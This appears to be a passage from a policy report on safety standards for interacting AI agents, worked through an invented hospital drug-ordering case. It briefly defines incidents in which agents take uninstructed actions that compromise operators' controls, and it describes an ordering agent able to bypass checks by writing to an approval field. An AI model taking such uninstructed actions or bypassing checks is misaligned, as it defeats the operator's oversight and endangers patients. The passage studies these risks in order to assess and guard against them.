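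A sector profile adapts general requirements to one field. NIST's control overlays do this for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that people writing an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. A hospital profile could set how long a sepsis prescription may wait, which a general committee could not sensibly do. However, a profile tends to inherit the limits of the document it adapts. NIST's AI overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A profile based on them could easily miss the drug shortage described earlier, because the stock records were accurate, available and secure throughout.

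Finally, a committee can write a new standard for mixed systems. It could cover matters that have no obvious place elsewhere, such as how several organisations choose reference agents. It would also take the longest. ISO (2026) gives most of the new standards proposed in August 2026 a 36-month development track.

A hospital profile is probably the best place to start, because people who know the wards can help to write it. If profiles in several sectors come to share requirements, a committee can move those into a system-level part. The committee should amend component standards wherever that part depends on information only vendors have. A separate standard makes sense later, if systems that cross organisations need rules that don't fit anywhere else.

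### Prescriptive and goal-based requirements

A prescriptive requirement specifies what to do, such as "When a new kidney result arrives, the software shall cancel any earlier verification of the dose." A goal-based requirement specifies the result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it, such as "No patient shall continue to receive a dose that the latest results show to be unsafe." An assessor could check the prescriptive requirement in an afternoon, but checking the goal-based one requires an assurance case and someone competent to judge it.

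Prescriptive requirements are better when different organisations have to do the same thing. Li and colleagues' left-yielding and right-yielding warehouse robots could each meet the goal "give way safely" and still collide. A standard should therefore prescribe conventions such as the meaning of "approved", the identifiers in shared logs and which instruction takes priority. It should also prescribe simple, proven remedies for well-known hazards.

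Goal-based requirements work better than prescriptive rules when designs differ or change quickly. A rule that vendors must re-test after every model update doesn't cover an agent whose saved notes change its behaviour between updates. A requirement that evidence describe the agent's current behaviour covers both kinds of change. Requiring a fixed number of tests can also mislead, since 3,000 runs that share memory may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones.

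In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt warns that rigid, prescriptive standards may become obsolete as AI changes. He reports a suggestion from a standards summit in Glasgow that process standards, which describe how to evaluate a system rigorously, could adapt better. For example, a standard could require the checking agent and the doctor to screen the same harmful drafts, without specifying what kind of agent the hospital uses. Pratt adds that this approach needs trusted assessors with the authority to communicate their expert judgements. Two assessors could still reach different verdicts on the same hospital, so the committee should publish examples of evidence it considers adequate and inadequate.

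### Seven clauses before and after

The table gives one invented example clause for each of the seven assumptions that can fail in a mixed system. The operator is the organisation that runs the assembled system, here the hospital.

| Failed assumption | Before | After | Required evidence and who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe parts with conforming interfaces make a safe whole | The agent shall use the specified message format. | The agent shall use the specified format, and the vendors and operator shall agree on what each message means and what its receiver may infer from it. | Each vendor lists what its agent infers. The operator supplies pair tests that include valid but misleading messages. |
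| The participants are known at design time | The developer shall list the system's components and users. | The operator shall keep a current list of agents, people and links, and shall restrict any unlisted participant to actions that cannot cause a listed hazard. | The operator supplies the list, a comparison with actual permissions and logs, and a test with an unlisted agent. |
| Failures are independent | A second check shall review every high-risk output. | The operator shall count a second check as protection only to the extent that it catches what the first check missed. | The operator supplies the joint miss rate. Vendors disclose the models, data and settings that their agents use. |
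| The human is an attentive fallback | A competent person shall be able to override the system. | The people in each role shall detect and correct harmful outputs at the claimed rate under the heaviest planned workload. | The operator supplies detection rates and waiting times from trials with its own staff. |
| Abilities are bounded by the intended use | The developer shall state the agent's intended use. | The developer shall also state what the agent can do with its tools, and a control outside the model shall block every forbidden action. | The vendor supplies the capability envelope and its tests. The operator supplies the permissions and tests of the blocks. |
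| One organisation answers for the whole | The organisation shall manage the risks of its AI system. | For each link between organisations, the parties shall name who can change it, who can stop it and who investigates an incident. | Both organisations supply the signed agreement and the results of a joint shutdown drill. |
| Evidence lasts until the design changes | The developer shall re-assess the agent after modifying it. | Every item of evidence shall have an expiry date and a list of changes, anywhere in the system, that end its validity. | Vendors and suppliers give notice of changes. The operator supplies a register of evidence and the new test results. |

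The operator has to supply most of the joint evidence, since no vendor can observe the whole ward. A small hospital might not have the staff to collect it. Hospitals that use the same agents could share test cases and results about the agents, but each would still need to test the agents with its own doctors and workload.

The requirement for a complete list of agents may also be hard to meet. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, warns that the number of agents is likely to grow so fast that one central inventory of them all would hardly be workable. It suggests collecting basic data from the platforms that run the agents, including each agent's identifier, owner, triggers, connectors and data sources. Software could probably find many of the links from the connectors and data sources. But ITU's examples don't include the people who act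 on an agent's output, so the hospital would have to add the doctor and nurse itself.

### What agencies and committees are preparing

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It describes three areas of work: supporting industry-led standards, removing barriers to shared protocols, and researching security and identity. To support industry-led standards, NIST's work includes analysing gaps and writing voluntary guidelines. The initiative is a programme of work, so nobody can conform to it yet.

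*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports the public's responses to NIST's questions about agent security. Commenters widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting for agents. This is some support for profiles and amendments over an entirely new standard, although the responses cover only security.

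Of these projects, NIST's overlays come closest to a document for mixed systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) confirms that the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026. NIST renamed it because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST has not changed its earlier documents, so an assessor should search for both names.

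The project treats multi-agent systems as a separate use case, but its page doesn't list a draft for it. In a January outline, NIST (2026) planned to cover single-agent and multi-agent systems together in IR 8605D, the last of five volumes, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. It intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the 2026 fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June. On 20 October, the project page still had only a concept paper and the January outline, so the timetable has probably slipped. The overlays will also be optional, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

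NIST's outline proposes a field beside each control for the assumptions behind it, which would be useful in any standard. For a control on access rights, the hospital could write "assumes that no agent can obtain permissions from another agent", and an assessor could check whether that is true. The overlays also assume that an organisation already has a security programme and has applied NIST's baseline of controls for moderate-impact systems. A hospital can check whether it meets these conditions, but not whether a stranger whose agent contacts it does.

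NIST will also have to define "multi-agent system" carefully. It describes one as several agents "working in concert" and operating cooperatively. The hospital's ordering and restocking agents affect each other through the stock list but don't cooperate. Under NIST's description, the hospital could reasonably treat them as two single agents and skip the multi-agent part. The definition Reid and colleagues use would include them, because it depends only on whether agents can affect what the others do or know.

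A newer document has a similar gap. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. This definition can usefully cover a group of agents, but it excludes actions that an attacker instructed. It also wouldn't cover the hospital's late antibiotic, where every agent was doing its assigned job, so a hospital that recorded only control incidents would have no record of the delay.

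NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, revocable access. It should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations followed by a practice guide.

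ISO's list includes ISO/NP 26983, a proposed governance framework for agent trustworthiness from the committee on distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains. The same document records that ITU approved F.748.93, a framework and requirements for AI agent interoperability, on 29 August 2026. Interoperability would help the hospital's agents exchange messages, but it would not by itself have prevented the late antibiotic, because the ordering agent received the word "unavailable" intact and misunderstood it.

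ISO and IEC develop information-technology standards through a joint committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 covers AI. The published highlights of the May 2026 plenary (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) include a survey on future standards but don't mention agents. The highlights are only a summary, so they don't show whether SC 42 has its own work on agents. Pratt describes formal ISO work on agent guidance as still in the early roadmapping stage.

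| Status at the end of October 2026 | Texts |
|---|---|
| Published or approved | Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*; ITU's F.748.93; the US agencies' incident practices; NIST's identity principles |
| Draft | ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, in its final ballot; the European logging standard prEN 18229-1, after public enquiry; the third edition of IEC 61508 Part 1, with voting open until 13 November |
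| Proposed or planned | NIST's multi-agent overlay; the update of SP 800-61; ISO/NP 26983 |

A published text may not cover interactions between agents. Reid and colleagues, for example, list Singapore's framework among their sources of guidance on single agents, which they treat as the building blocks of larger systems. The hospital can use the drafts when it writes contracts, as long as each contract names the draft's version, because the final text may differ.

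### Whether to secure single agents first

Some people think standards for interacting agents should wait. ITU's report concludes that multi-agent security standards should start with single-agent governance. One reason to start there is that governing even one agent is still an unsolved problem, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. Many failures in groups of agents also begin with one agent's mistake, so making each agent more reliable would prevent some of them.

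Reid and colleagues found that deliberately connected agents were still rare in mid-2026, so few organisations had much experience with them. In some customer-service systems, one agent passes a whole request to another and usually only one is active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. A committee that based detailed rules on these systems might require practices that suit simple handoffs but make no sense for agents that negotiate with one another.

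The argument against waiting is that better single agents can't prevent every interaction failure. Reid and colleagues therefore conclude that governance has to target the whole system. The kidney case is invented, so it shows only that such a failure is possible. The Überlingen collision was real, and it is evidence that two working protective systems can fail in combination, although neither was an AI agent.

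Standards also take years to write and revise. If ISO's members approve the proposed framework for agent trustworthiness and the committee uses its full 36 months, the standard will appear in late 2029 at the earliest. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 as expected, it will come almost 17 years after the second. A committee that waits until connected agents are common could therefore publish its first requirements several years after organisations needed them.

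Figures on how quickly organisations are adopting these systems seem to conflict. iStart's *AI agents are booming, deployments are not* cites data from the software company Databricks showing that use of multi-agent systems rose 327% in four months. The rise was from a very low base, and only 19% of organisations had deployed agents at all. Computer Weekly reports a survey of 1,600 executives at large companies in which 90% of organisations were already "using or exploring" multi-agent systems. The survey came from Celonis, another software supplier, and a company that had only discussed the idea could count as exploring it.

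Reid and colleagues' finding is also limited, because they thank ten people for consultation on industry practice, and conversations with a small selection of organisations can't establish how common connected agents are across a whole economy. The three sources also measure different things and could all be right, since connected agents could be rare, widely discussed and growing quickly at the same time.

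None of these figures measures unplanned links, which matter more for safety. The hospital would not have called its stock list a multi-agent system.

The most useful evidence would be a count of incidents where every agent met its own specification. If that count stayed near zero as links multiplied, it would be a reason to wait. But nobody can make this count if incident reports cover only agents that disobeyed. NIST's planned Part B on unintended harm could help if it includes cases where nothing malfunctioned.

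The two sides are closer than they seem, since ITU also wants unforeseen interactions considered early. A reasonable compromise is to require evidence about interactions now and settle the technical details later. Listing links, testing safeguards together and giving evidence an expiry date should be useful whatever protocol agents use in 2029. It is too early to fix a set of reference agents or a single acceptable failure rate for every sector. This compromise adds cost for organisations whose agents turn out to have few links, but they would have short lists and few joint tests to run.

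### Who judges conformity

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) identifies developers, deployers and independent third parties as three groups that can carry out assurance. In the hospital, the vendors know their agents best but can't see the whole ward. Hospital staff can, but may be under pressure to approve a system the hospital has already paid for. An outside assessor has less reason to favour a particular result but depends on others for access.

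The hospital should therefore have an independent assessor judge its claims about the whole system, while its own staff run most of the tests. Finding an assessor may take time. The department counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, but third-party firms were a relatively small part of it. Pratt reports that demand for independent assurance is low and that companies request monitoring after deployment less than any other assurance service. One reason he gives is concern about exposing proprietary systems. The supplier might accept an assessor who can inspect its test records under a confidentiality agreement but not copy them.

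The governance tier also limits what the assessor can conclude. Once the supplier's agent joins, the assessor needs the supplier's consent for some of the evidence. If a patient's own agent contacts the hospital, the assessor can judge only the limits the hospital places on that agent, and the certificate should not imply that anyone assessed the agent itself.

### The decision on the hospital's system

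The assessor can make one of three decisions.

| Decision | Finding that leads to it |
|---|---|
| Accept | Every listed hazard has a tested control, joint tests support the claimed rate of harmful orders, staff meet their targets on the worst shift, and both organisations have signed the agreement on changes, logs and stopping |
| Accept with conditions | Some evidence is missing, but a limit that the hospital controls prevents or catches the harm until the evidence is complete |
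| Refuse | A serious hazard remains that no such limit covers, or nobody can show who has authority over an important link |

Suppose the hospital claims that at most one harmful order every ten days will get past the checking agent and the doctor. In the first joint test, 25 of 1,000 harmful drafts get past both. At 20 harmful drafts a day, that is one harmful order every two days, or five times the claimed rate. The assessor refuses the system because of this rate and because the ordering agent can still bypass both checks by writing to the approval field.

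The hospital then removes the permission and adds the date check for new test results. It repeats the joint test with 1,000 new harmful drafts. This time 5 get past every check, which comes to one harmful order every ten days.

This matches the claim, but a count of only 5 misses could be partly luck. The 95% upper limit is about 10.5 misses per 1,000 drafts, or roughly one harmful order every five days. To support its claim at that level of confidence, the hospital would have to test about 1,100 more harmful drafts without a miss. The supplier still hasn't signed the agreement on notice of changes, and nobody has tested whether the restocking agent recovers after a short delivery.

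The assessor now accepts the system with conditions:

- The hospital uses the ordering and checking agents on one ward only, and a pharmacist reviews every draft until the additional joint tests support the claim.
- The restocking agent stays disconnected, and the pharmacy orders by hand, until the supplier signs the agreement and the agent passes a simulation that starts with a half-empty shelf.
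- The acceptance ends after 90 days, or as soon as a re-assessment trigger invalidates evidence that it depends on.

The first ward produces about 50 drafts a day, one of them harmful. Even at the upper limit of 10.5 misses per 1,000 harmful drafts, the agent and doctor together would let through about one harmful order every three months, and the pharmacist could still catch it. The 90-day limit matters because temporary conditions can easily become permanent. The acceptance should also name the person responsible for each condition and require the hospital to report any change.

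If the hospital meets every condition and the staged trials go well, the assessor can accept the system ward by ward. If the supplier refuses to give notice of changes, the assessor can reject the system with the restocking agent and still accept the smaller system without it. The certificate should name the agents, their versions, and the wards and staffing patterns it covers.

A finding of conformity would show only that the hospital has good evidence for the rate it claimed, not that one harmful order every ten days is acceptable. Clinicians, patients and regulators should agree on an acceptable rate before anyone runs the tests, and they may well ask for a lower rate than this.
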